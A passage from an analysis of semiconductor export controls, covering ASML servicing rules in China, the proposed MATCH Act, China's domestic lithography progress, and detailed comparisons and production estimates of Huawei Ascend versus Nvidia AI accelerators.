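The United States could restrict those sales under its own law by withdrawing the exemption that the foreign direct product rule gives the Netherlands and Japan. Although ASML is Dutch, it would find the rule hard to ignore because it sells to American chipmakers and depends on American technology, including light sources from Cymer, the San Diego company it bought in 2013.

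### Servicing the machines already in China

Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and the allied rules on servicing them are much looser than the American ones. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies do so, even for machines those companies may no longer sell there.

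A ban on new sales limits how much a Chinese chipmaker can expand but doesn't affect the machines it already has. A ban on servicing would reduce those machines' output. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that ASML machines already installed in China produce every advanced chip the country makes. It also says Chinese factories have prepared for a servicing ban by hiring outside engineers and using grey-market parts to keep older machines running. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce production gradually, over several years.

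China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026. A ban on sales and servicing would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House and Senate in April 2026. It would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China and name five Chinese companies in law as restricted: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require American officials to start talks with allied governments at once. They would ask for country-wide controls on key tools and a policy of refusing licences for exports to the restricted factories and for servicing there.

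The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to comply. After that, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group. The United States would then be imposing its control on the foreign supplier, whereas the old foreign availability test required it to lift its own control if talks with the supplier's government failed.

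The bill's sponsors, like exporters who claim foreign availability, start from the fact that American companies have to refuse orders their foreign competitors can accept. The sponsors propose to restrict the competitors as well. Whether this would work depends on the allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align allied controls "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". If the Netherlands complied resentfully, it might enforce the rules less strictly or help ASML reduce its use of American parts, and the United States would then lose some of the influence the bill relies on.

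A House committee approved the bill on 22 April. Lawmakers have since dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, which etch wafers at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware. In July, members of Congress moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

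The MATCH Act may still be left out of this year's defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considers the Act too broad and says Congress may have to leave it until 2027 if it cannot amend the text in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against it in Washington that week, and the European trade commissioner had objected to controls that one ally imposes on another. A new Congress begins in January, so the Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if this Congress does not pass it.

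### The Chinese immersion DUV machine

If the United States cut off ASML's sales and servicing, China would depend on its own machines. On 27 July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Reuters then named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, citing a single unnamed source, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from two lithography companies, the Huawei-linked start-up Yuliangsheng and the older, state-backed SMEE.

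Aishengna reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first were due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, which intended to test them on their production lines before using them for volume output. None of the companies has confirmed this, and nobody has shown a machine in public. The reports are plausible because SMIC had been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025, and company records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

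ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026). It expected to ship about 130 in 2026, so five Chinese machines would equal just under 4% of that number. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 170 machines a year. If Aishengna meets its target of 20, that would equal about 12% of ASML's planned capacity.

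Under the law, sufficient quantity for a controlled country means enough for its military. If each finished wafer needs 40 exposures, five machines that each expose 100 wafers an hour for 20 hours a day could process 250 wafers a day, or about 90,000 a year. This is very little for a national chip industry but may be plenty for radars and missiles. An official who counted only military uses could find that a handful of working machines was a sufficient quantity, and the case would then depend on the machines' quality.

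### Overlay, throughput and yield

Yuliangsheng's Chinese machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Those figures are little help in comparing it with ASML's machines. The Financial Times likened its design to ASML's NXT:1950i of 2008, which already had a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's newest immersion machines have the same aperture and resolution. Since 2008, ASML has mainly made its machines faster, more reliable and more accurate at aligning exposures.

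Overlay matters most in multipatterning. Suppose a factory uses two exposures to print lines 19 nanometres wide and 19 nanometres apart. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nanometres, the overlay of the NXT:1950i, the gap on one side of a line shrinks to 16.5 nanometres and the gap on the other grows to 21.5, an error of 13%. At 1.5 nanometres, the limit that separates the NXT:2000i from older models, the error is 8%. Larger errors cause more short circuits and broken connections, so fewer chips on each wafer work.

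Aishengna has published no overlay or throughput figures for its immersion machine. Tom's Hardware compares it with a current ASML flagship that handles 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres, but that overlay figure is almost certainly out of date, since it is the same as for the 2008 model. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a simpler Chinese DUV scanner with a specified overlay of 15 nanometres. Factories use such scanners for coarser layers, so the figure is a poor guide to the immersion machine's overlay, but it does suggest how advanced SMEE's production-ready technology was at the time.

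No yield figures are available for the Chinese machine either. Even with ASML's equipment, SMIC has often had low and inconsistent yields when pushing its DUV machines beyond their intended limits to make Huawei's most advanced designs, according to the policy journal American Affairs. A machine with worse overlay would make those yields worse. The day after the first report, analysts at JP Morgan Chase wrote to investors that making a handful of machines differs from making ones that work dependably "over thousands of wafer runs".

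### How much of the Chinese machine is Chinese

Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan, and late deliveries from suppliers have held its 2026 output to about five machines. A machine with Japanese parts can still count as a non-US source under Part 768, but reliance on those parts means Japan could slow Chinese production, so the supply is not yet free of foreign government control.

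In November 2026 SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems and that the equipment was moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The claim is hard to interpret without knowing which models it covers. SMEE's most advanced product on sale is a 90 nm non-immersion machine, and the AI Futures Project describes its sales as negligible. A percentage of components also counts a bracket the same as a lens. If the remaining 10% includes the projection optics or the laser, SMEE might still be unable to build a machine without imports.

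Factories also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A factory that used Japanese photoresist in a fully Chinese scanner would still be exposed to a Japanese export ban, although it could stockpile photoresist for a while more easily than it could replace a scanner.

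### Whether the July reports refute the mid-2030s forecast

In June 2026, a month before the reports about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would reach large-scale commercial use of immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) presented the July news as an embarrassment for the forecasters, but five machines awaiting tests do not meet that milestone.

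In the industry method, the forecasters measured how long the world's chip industry took to develop a technology and added that time to the year China started. Thirty years passed between the first DUV tool for research in 1988 and TSMC's commercial 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when SMEE began, gives a forecast of 2032. The forecasters also counted from ASML's first commercial DUV tool in 1991, which gives 27 years. Adding 27 years to 2011, the year of SMEE's first comparable tool, gives 2038.

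The product method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model. It puts Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype about level with ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace, China would reach the milestone between 2033 and 2036.

| Milestone | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
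| Immersion DUV in large-scale 7 nm production | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV in large-scale 5 nm production | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

The forecasters already knew that Yuliangsheng was aiming for mass production as early as 2027, and they expected a machine similar to the NXT:1950i. The July reports describe roughly that machine, perhaps a year early. The reports are a reason to lean towards the early end of the forecast range, but they do not refute that range.

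The method may give dates that are too late, because ASML was not trying to make 7 nm chips throughout the years from 1991 to 2018. It built the machines that chipmakers wanted at the time, and for much of that period nobody wanted anything so fine. Chinese engineers know the target from the start. They also know which designs worked, can take apart ASML machines that China has already bought, and have hired former ASML employees. The forecasters mention most of these advantages, as well as hacking and AI's growing help to engineers, but leave them out of the calculated dates.

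There are also reasons to expect a later date. ASML could draw on suppliers that already led the world, such as Zeiss in optics, and on demanding customers such as TSMC and Intel. Chinese chipmakers long avoided domestic lithography machines, and a Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run one in its factory. That obstacle is now smaller because SMIC is testing one, and since the end of 2025 China has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from domestic suppliers.

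Other forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. The industry analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. A UBS analyst compared China's position to ASML's in 2004 and thought immersion machines could reach mass production in two to five years, according to *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* in Tom's Hardware. China could mass-produce immersion machines in 2030 and still need several years to make 7 nm chips on them in volume. Chinese industry leaders have proposed only a trial 7 nm line with domestic equipment as a goal for 2030, which is consistent with large-scale production in the early 2030s. The best early evidence against the forecast would be if 20 machines were delivered in 2027 and worked on SMIC's advanced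 production lines.

### EUV

China is much further from a substitute for EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project coordinated by Huawei had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. It produces EUV light but has made no chips. Engineers built it partly from components of older ASML machines and second-hand parts bought through intermediaries, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

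In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that mass production was three to five years away and that the company claimed 90% of the source was Chinese. ASML's production machines have sources of roughly 600 watts. With the same optics and photoresist, exposure time is inversely proportional to power, so a wafer that needs 15 seconds of light from ASML's source would need ten minutes from a 15-watt one. A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by a different method, but exposure would still take six times as long as with ASML's source.

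A light source is also only one part of an EUV scanner, which needs mirrors smooth to a fraction of a nanometre and stages that move the wafer and the mask in step. Claims that electron-beam machines offer a way round EUV are even weaker. These machines draw a pattern point by point, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that this makes them far too slow for producing AI chips in volume, though they are useful for research and for making masks.

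### Etching, deposition and measurement

Chinese companies are much stronger in the tools that add and remove material than in lithography. Domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. The share was over 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography.

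The lithography figure is misleading because most of those machines make older chips or are used in packaging, where the patterns are much coarser. China can buy nearly a fifth of its lithography equipment at home and still have no domestic replacement for any advanced scanner. Counts of encryption products were misleading in the same way when they combined weak and strong programs.

The figures for etching and deposition tools are better evidence because chipmakers have bought these tools in volume and used them in production. Naura, now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, more than four times its revenue for all of 2020. AMEC, which makes etchers and helped bring about the 2015 finding of foreign availability, increased its revenue by more than 30% in 2025. Tom's Hardware describes the etching, deposition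 and cleaning tools of Naura, AMEC and ACM Research as world-class.

Sales do not prove that Chinese tools match foreign ones in quality. Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy the best American tools, and the rule on domestic equipment will make future market shares an even poorer guide to what they would choose. With the Chinese share at just over 40%, foreign companies still supplied more than half of the market. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC called the Chinese tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a reason to sound gloomy because they were asking for state support, but they also had direct experience of the tools, which their companies make or use.

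Part of the difference from lithography is technical. An etcher treats a whole wafer at once, while a lithography machine has to project a pattern through nearly perfect optics as it moves the wafer at high speed and positions it to within a nanometre or two. Very few companies can make the optics, and a slightly worse copy prints patterns that do not line up.

Inspection and measurement tools get less attention but could also hold China back. Factories use them to find defects and identify which step caused them. Without good ones, engineers may not be able to tell whether a new Chinese scanner or something else on the line caused a bad wafer, which would slow testing of the scanner. SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked company, showed measurement tools alongside etching and deposition tools at a trade fair in March 2025, but this is much weaker evidence than Naura's sales.

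The table applies the four legal criteria to supply for China as of early December 2026. The quantity entries refer to military need, not total demand.

| Tool | Available-in-fact | Non-US source | Sufficient quantity | Comparable quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | No; the Chinese prototype has made no chips | ASML, which cannot sell to China | No | No Chinese equivalent |
| Newest immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | No, because of Dutch controls | ASML | No new supply | No known Chinese equivalent |
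| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1980Di) | Yes, for factories that can get a licence | ASML | Yes, while Dutch licences continue | Yes; capable of 7 nm with multipatterning |
| Chinese immersion DUV | Barely; first deliveries due in 2026 | Aishengna, with Japanese parts | Possibly, if officials count only chips for weapons | Unproven; overlay, throughput and yield unpublished |
| Etching and deposition | Yes | Naura, AMEC, Tokyo Electron | Probably | Good for many steps; unproven for the most advanced |
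| Inspection and measurement | In part | SiCarrier and other Chinese makers | Uncertain | Probably not for advanced chips |

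## Chinese and American AI accelerators compared on performance

Chinese factories make AI accelerators with immersion DUV machines, while TSMC uses EUV machines to make Nvidia's. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in 2025 that a single Huawei chip lagged behind Nvidia's because US sanctions kept Huawei out of TSMC's factories, according to China Daily. He argued that Huawei could make up the difference by linking thousands of chips. Whether a Chinese accelerator is of comparable quality therefore depends on which Nvidia product it would replace and how the buyer would use it.

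### Specifications of single chips

A chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the numbers it works on. A chip designed for shorter numbers typically does twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Developers used to train models mainly with 16-bit numbers. Many now use 8-bit numbers for part of training and 4-bit numbers to run finished models.

The table gives speeds in trillions of operations a second. Most of the Huawei figures come from the roadmap in Xu's *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The Ascend 960DT figures come from a revised roadmap, reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The speed of the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, is based on an estimate in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. A dash means there is no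 firm figure.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | about 16,700 | 288 | 22 | — | planned for late 2026 |
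| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 | no 8-bit floating point | 128 | 3.2 | — | 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | — | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | — | 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | — | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | — | in volume from about the end of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | — | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | — | planned for early 2027 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 250 | — | — | — | — | by 2025 |

The H20 is easy to beat at arithmetic because Nvidia slowed it down to stay under US limits, but Nvidia left its memory fast. The Ascend 910C is five times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic and has a third more memory, but its memory bandwidth is a fifth lower. The 950DT matches the H20's bandwidth and beats its other listed specifications. Even the Siyuan 590, which McGuire puts at 80% of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, is faster than the H20 at 16-bit arithmetic.

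The H200 is much harder to match. The 950DT has about half its 8-bit speed. The 960DT would match its arithmetic speed and have twice the memory and bandwidth, but it would arrive nearly three years after the H200. In December 2025 McGuire expected no Chinese chip to surpass the H200 until the end of 2027. Huawei has since brought its next chip forward by nine months, as Cooter (2026) reported in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*.

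Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and Rubin, do 4.5 times and nearly 17 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Huawei's plans do not close that gap. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, would do 7,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than half as many as Rubin. Its planned memory bandwidth of 38.4 terabytes a second would exceed Rubin's, but Nvidia will have newer chips by then.

### Announced and measured speeds

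Makers' figures are theoretical maximums, and figures for chips not yet on sale can change. In 2025 Huawei planned an 8-bit speed of 4,000 teraflops and a 4-bit speed of 8,000 for the Ascend 970, due in 2028. A year later the headline 4-bit figure had risen to 14,000, while the 8-bit figure, which matters more for training, had fallen to 3,600. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei also doubled the planned 4-bit speed of the 960PR, a version of the Ascend 960 for reading prompts and making recommendations.

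Independent measurements are scarce. According to TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, Huawei's original Ascend 910, from 2019, reached about 90% of the A100's score in a standard training test when each ran in a 512-chip cluster. The test used ResNet-50, an image recognition model that is tiny by today's standards. TSMC made that version of the 910, so the result is evidence of Huawei's design skill but not of what Chinese factories can produce.

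In the most useful recent comparison, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to McGuire. McGuire's appendix instead names the H200 as the comparison chip, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The 910C has 79% of the Nvidia chips' arithmetic speed according to its specifications, so it lost about a quarter of its expected relative performance. If the 950DT lost as much, it would perform about 38% as well as an H200 at 8 bits, instead of the 51% that the specifications imply.

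That result may not apply to the 950 series, which has a new design. Huawei's own claims are more favourable. It presented its Atlas 350 card, built around the 950PR, as almost three times as fast as the H20 at running models, according to a ServerNews headline. In a question session summarised by Huawei (2026), Xu called the results of training tests on the 950DT "pretty good" but gave no numbers. Outsiders should soon be able to measure performance themselves. Huawei planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and in other markets from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

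### What a cluster can make up for

Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators, so they care about the speed of the whole cluster. A company with weaker chips can use more of them, but it then needs more electricity, connections and repairs to do the same amount of work.

Huawei's Atlas 900 cluster links 384 Ascend 910C chips and does 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's NVL72 system links 72 Blackwell chips and does about 180 quadrillion. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei cluster drew about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia system about 145.

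| | Atlas 900 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations a second (quadrillions) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Kilowatts per quadrillion operations a second | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The Huawei cluster as a whole is more powerful than the Nvidia system, but it needs about 230 chips and 335 kilowatts to do what the Nvidia system does with 72 chips and 145 kilowatts. A data centre with a fixed power supply could do less than half as much arithmetic with the Huawei equipment.

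The comparison is even less favourable to Huawei for the next generation. Xu said in 2025 that the Atlas 950 cluster, with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. The NVL144 is a single rack, while the Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets over 1,000 square metres, so it would take about 24 Huawei cabinets to match one Nvidia rack. The "144" is the number of pieces of silicon, and each Rubin chip contains two. On Xu's figures, one Rubin chip would therefore match 17 Ascend 950DTs in 8-bit arithmetic.

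A cluster with more chips also fails more often. Suppose an accelerator fails once in five years on average, and each failure sets the whole cluster back half an hour because engineers have to restart the training run from its last saved state. A cluster of 480 Rubin chips, which would match the Atlas 950's 8-bit speed, would have a failure about every 91 hours and lose 0.5% of its time. The Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, would have one every five hours and lose 9%. Spare chips and faster restarts would reduce the loss. Xu also said that Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, but better links don't prevent chips from failing.

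Chips in a cluster also spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips as the Atlas 900 and does nearly 27 times as many operations a second (counting 8-bit operations for the Atlas 950 and 16-bit operations for the Atlas 900), but Huawei expected it to train models only 17 times as fast.

These costs may matter less in China than elsewhere. McGuire, who opposes selling American chips to China, accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation, and a Chinese company that cannot buy Blackwell chips may gladly pay for the extra power. But power supply can still limit the size of a system. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm, said that the power supply of a single data centre campus was one reason for the size of the largest system Huawei is building, which has 256,000 accelerators. Huawei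 said in a press release (2026) that deployment of that system has begun, and in its account of the question session that testing is under way.

Reports disagree about the planned size of the Ascend 960 clusters. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 (2026), in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, reported that Huawei had cut the number of linked chips from 15,488 to 4,096, and cited an expert who blamed shortages of production capacity and memory. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still gave 15,488 chips and a top speed of 120 quintillion operations a second.

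Both could be right if they describe different chips. Dividing 120 quintillion by 15,488 gives 7.7 quadrillion operations per second per chip, which is close to the 4-bit speed of the 960PR. ServerNews lists the 4,096-chip cluster at 16 quintillion, which fits the 960DT. If so, the cluster designed for training is the smaller one. Huawei says its 960 system can train and run models with up to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model (Li, 2026, *Huawei Connect 2026*).

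### Running models and training them

A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed.

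A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read it from memory, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed, but its limit is only 69. The limit would be 57 for the 950DT and 23 for the 950PR. Operators share each reading among many users, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, but the example shows why a chip can be a good substitute for either prefill or decode and a poor one for the other. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training.

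Training a model demands more of the hardware than running a finished one. The chips have to exchange results after every step, for weeks, and a fault in one can stop or corrupt the work of all. An operator running a finished model can divide it among small groups of chips and replace a group that fails.

In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its Ascend accelerators. It then trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, using 30% of their theoretical speed. These cases show that large-scale training on Ascend chips is possible, but Huawei designed the chips, the software and the models, and other companies would start out knowing less about them. Zhipu, an independent Chinese developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend hardware. GLM-Image is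 better evidence of what a customer can do, though it is far smaller than Pangu Ultra.

DeepSeek, by contrast, failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips for training, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers still did most of their training on Nvidia chips and relied more on domestic chips to run finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them. Xu expects much more training on the 950DT from 2027. That is plausible given the Pangu results, but Huawei sells the chip, which was still in testing.

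### Moving from CUDA to Chinese software

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that hides many of the differences between chips. PyTorch passes each operation to the accelerator's own software, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. If CANN has a fast routine for every operation in a model, the developer may have to change very little to run the model on Huawei's chips.

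Moving a model to a Chinese chip takes more work when the model relies on custom routines tuned for Nvidia chips, because engineers have to rewrite each one and check that it gives the right result at an acceptable speed. Small differences in rounding can also build up over a long training run until the model stops improving, and engineers may need days to find the cause. With a finished model, they have fewer routines to convert and can compare its answers directly with those from an Nvidia chip. This is one reason Chinese companies moved to domestic chips for running models before they did so for training.

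Huawei has made the move easier. In 2025 Xu promised to publish most of CANN by the end of the year and to open the interfaces of its compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. Huawei (2026) announced that CANN was fully open source and supported PyTorch, Triton (a language for writing custom routines) and vLLM (a program for running language models). Customers can now fix problems in CANN themselves, but published code does not guarantee that a given model runs well. In September the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board told new employees that the company's goal was for Ascend chips to run every AI model, which suggests that they could not yet.

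Other Chinese makers have their own software, so a program converted for Ascend may need converting again for a Cambricon chip. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major vendor at a Chinese industry conference that year showed its own cluster of linked chips, and that the number of chips varied between clusters. The Chinese industry as a whole is therefore a weaker substitute for Nvidia than you would expect from the number of its chip designs.

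### Where the parts came from

TechInsights also takes chips apart to find out who made them. In teardowns made public in October 2025, it found processor silicon from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several Ascend 910C samples. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of processor silicon for Huawei's 910B and 910C chips in 2023 and 2024.

A 910C made from these parts performs as its specifications and tests indicate, and a Chinese buyer can use it, but it is weak evidence of what China can make. Export controls bar Huawei from buying more of these parts. Once the stock runs out, a buyer can get only chips made in Chinese factories, and DeepSeek's 60% figure may not apply to them.

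On Huawei's roadmap, total processing performance (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed) falls from about 12,500 for the 910C to 8,000 for the 950 chips. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make powerful chips, and that TSMC may have made most or even all of the silicon in the earlier ones. The drop is a reason for suspicion, but Huawei's design choices could also explain it. Huawei redesigned the 950 for short numbers and gave it 2.5 times the 910C's link speed. The 950 is better at 8-bit floating-point work, which the 910C cannot do directly.

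A TechInsights teardown in December 2025 found a Huawei phone processor made with an SMIC process denser than its 7 nm, though still less dense than TSMC's 5 nm. McGuire's description of SMIC as stuck at 7 nm is therefore now too strong. Phone processors are much smaller than AI accelerators, and a single defect ruins less silicon, so a factory can make phone chips profitably with a process that would yield very few working accelerators.

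Huawei designed the memory in the 950 series itself but has given few details about its production. If a teardown of a 950DT bought on the open market found a processor from SMIC and memory from a Chinese factory, that would be much better evidence of independent supply than any specification.

### Comparable quality under the regulation

The argument that Chinese accelerators are comparable to American ones is strongest for whole systems. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley quoted in The Straits Times, argues that the effective gap is narrowing because of better packaging, optical links and joint design of software and hardware. A buyer who wants to run a model cares about the cost and speed of its answers and has little reason to care how many chips produced them. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's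 claim that customers have installed more than 1,000 clusters of 910C chips.

McGuire counters that American chips are improving faster. By total processing performance, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one at the end of 2025, and McGuire expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. The faster Ascend 960 schedule helps Huawei, but nine months make little difference against a lead as large as Rubin's. McGuire adds that Ascend chips are less reliable than Nvidia's. Huawei can make up for slower chips by clustering them only if it has enough of them, and Xu concedes that it cannot meet demand even in China.

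Part 768 may not cover AI accelerators, but its definition of comparable quality is still a useful standard. The definition starts with the characteristics in the control list, and for the most tightly controlled accelerators the main one is a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Huawei's 910C and 950DT both exceed 4,800. If BIS compared them with the control threshold, as it did with Chinese plasma etchers in 2015, they would pass this part of the test, and an exporter could argue that the control on every American accelerator should be removed.

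The rest of the definition greatly weakens that argument. Ascend and Nvidia chips have the same function and a broadly similar technological approach, but there are no public failure rates for judging maintainability and service life. The definition also covers attributes relevant to the control's purpose. For training large models, these include power use, links between chips, and software. Huawei is behind on power use and software, even where its links are very good.

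Huawei's 950DT is probably comparable to Nvidia's H20. It at least equals the H20 on paper in arithmetic, memory and bandwidth, and the main doubts concern its software and the lack of independent tests. The Chinese chips available in 2026 are not comparable to the H200. The 960DT could be comparable for running models in 2027 if it arrives on time and performs as announced, but for training, that would require proof from customers other than Huawei. No single Chinese chip is comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips. A Huawei cluster can exceed the speed of one Nvidia rack, but it needs so much more space and power for the same work that it is hard to call their performance comparable.

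## Estimates of how many AI accelerators China can make

A Chinese buyer can replace one fast American chip with several slower Chinese ones only if Chinese factories make enough of them. Forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 250,000 accelerators to "a few million". Much of the spread comes from differences in what forecasters count. Some count the processors that Chinese factories could make, others count the accelerators that Huawei can finish with all the memory it can get, and others count only those it could finish without foreign memory.

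### From wafers to finished accelerators

An estimate starts with the number of wafers a factory processes and subtracts the losses at each later step. Suppose SMIC sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend 950. Each chip contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power.

1. **Dies per wafer.** A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Rectangles do not fill a circle, so about 143 dies fit on it, fewer than the 177 that simple division gives.
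2. **Yield.** If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is e^(−A × d), where A is the area of the die and d the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, at 137 square millimetres each. At the same defect rate, 35% of the 400-millimetre dies work. A wafer then gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips.
3. **Processors per year.** SMIC's 120,000 wafers provide the processors for 3 million chips.
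4. **Memory.** The 950DT, the version for training and for generating answers, takes four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. If all of them suited the 950DT and went to Huawei, they would be enough for 500,000 chips.
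5. **Packaging.** If 80% of the assemblies succeed, Huawei finishes 400,000 accelerators.
6. **Conversion.** A 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, so the year's output equals about 200,000 H100s, or 89,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

In this example, Huawei has enough processors for 3 million accelerators but only enough memory to finish 400,000. Doubling the memory supply would double output, while a better yield at SMIC would not increase it.

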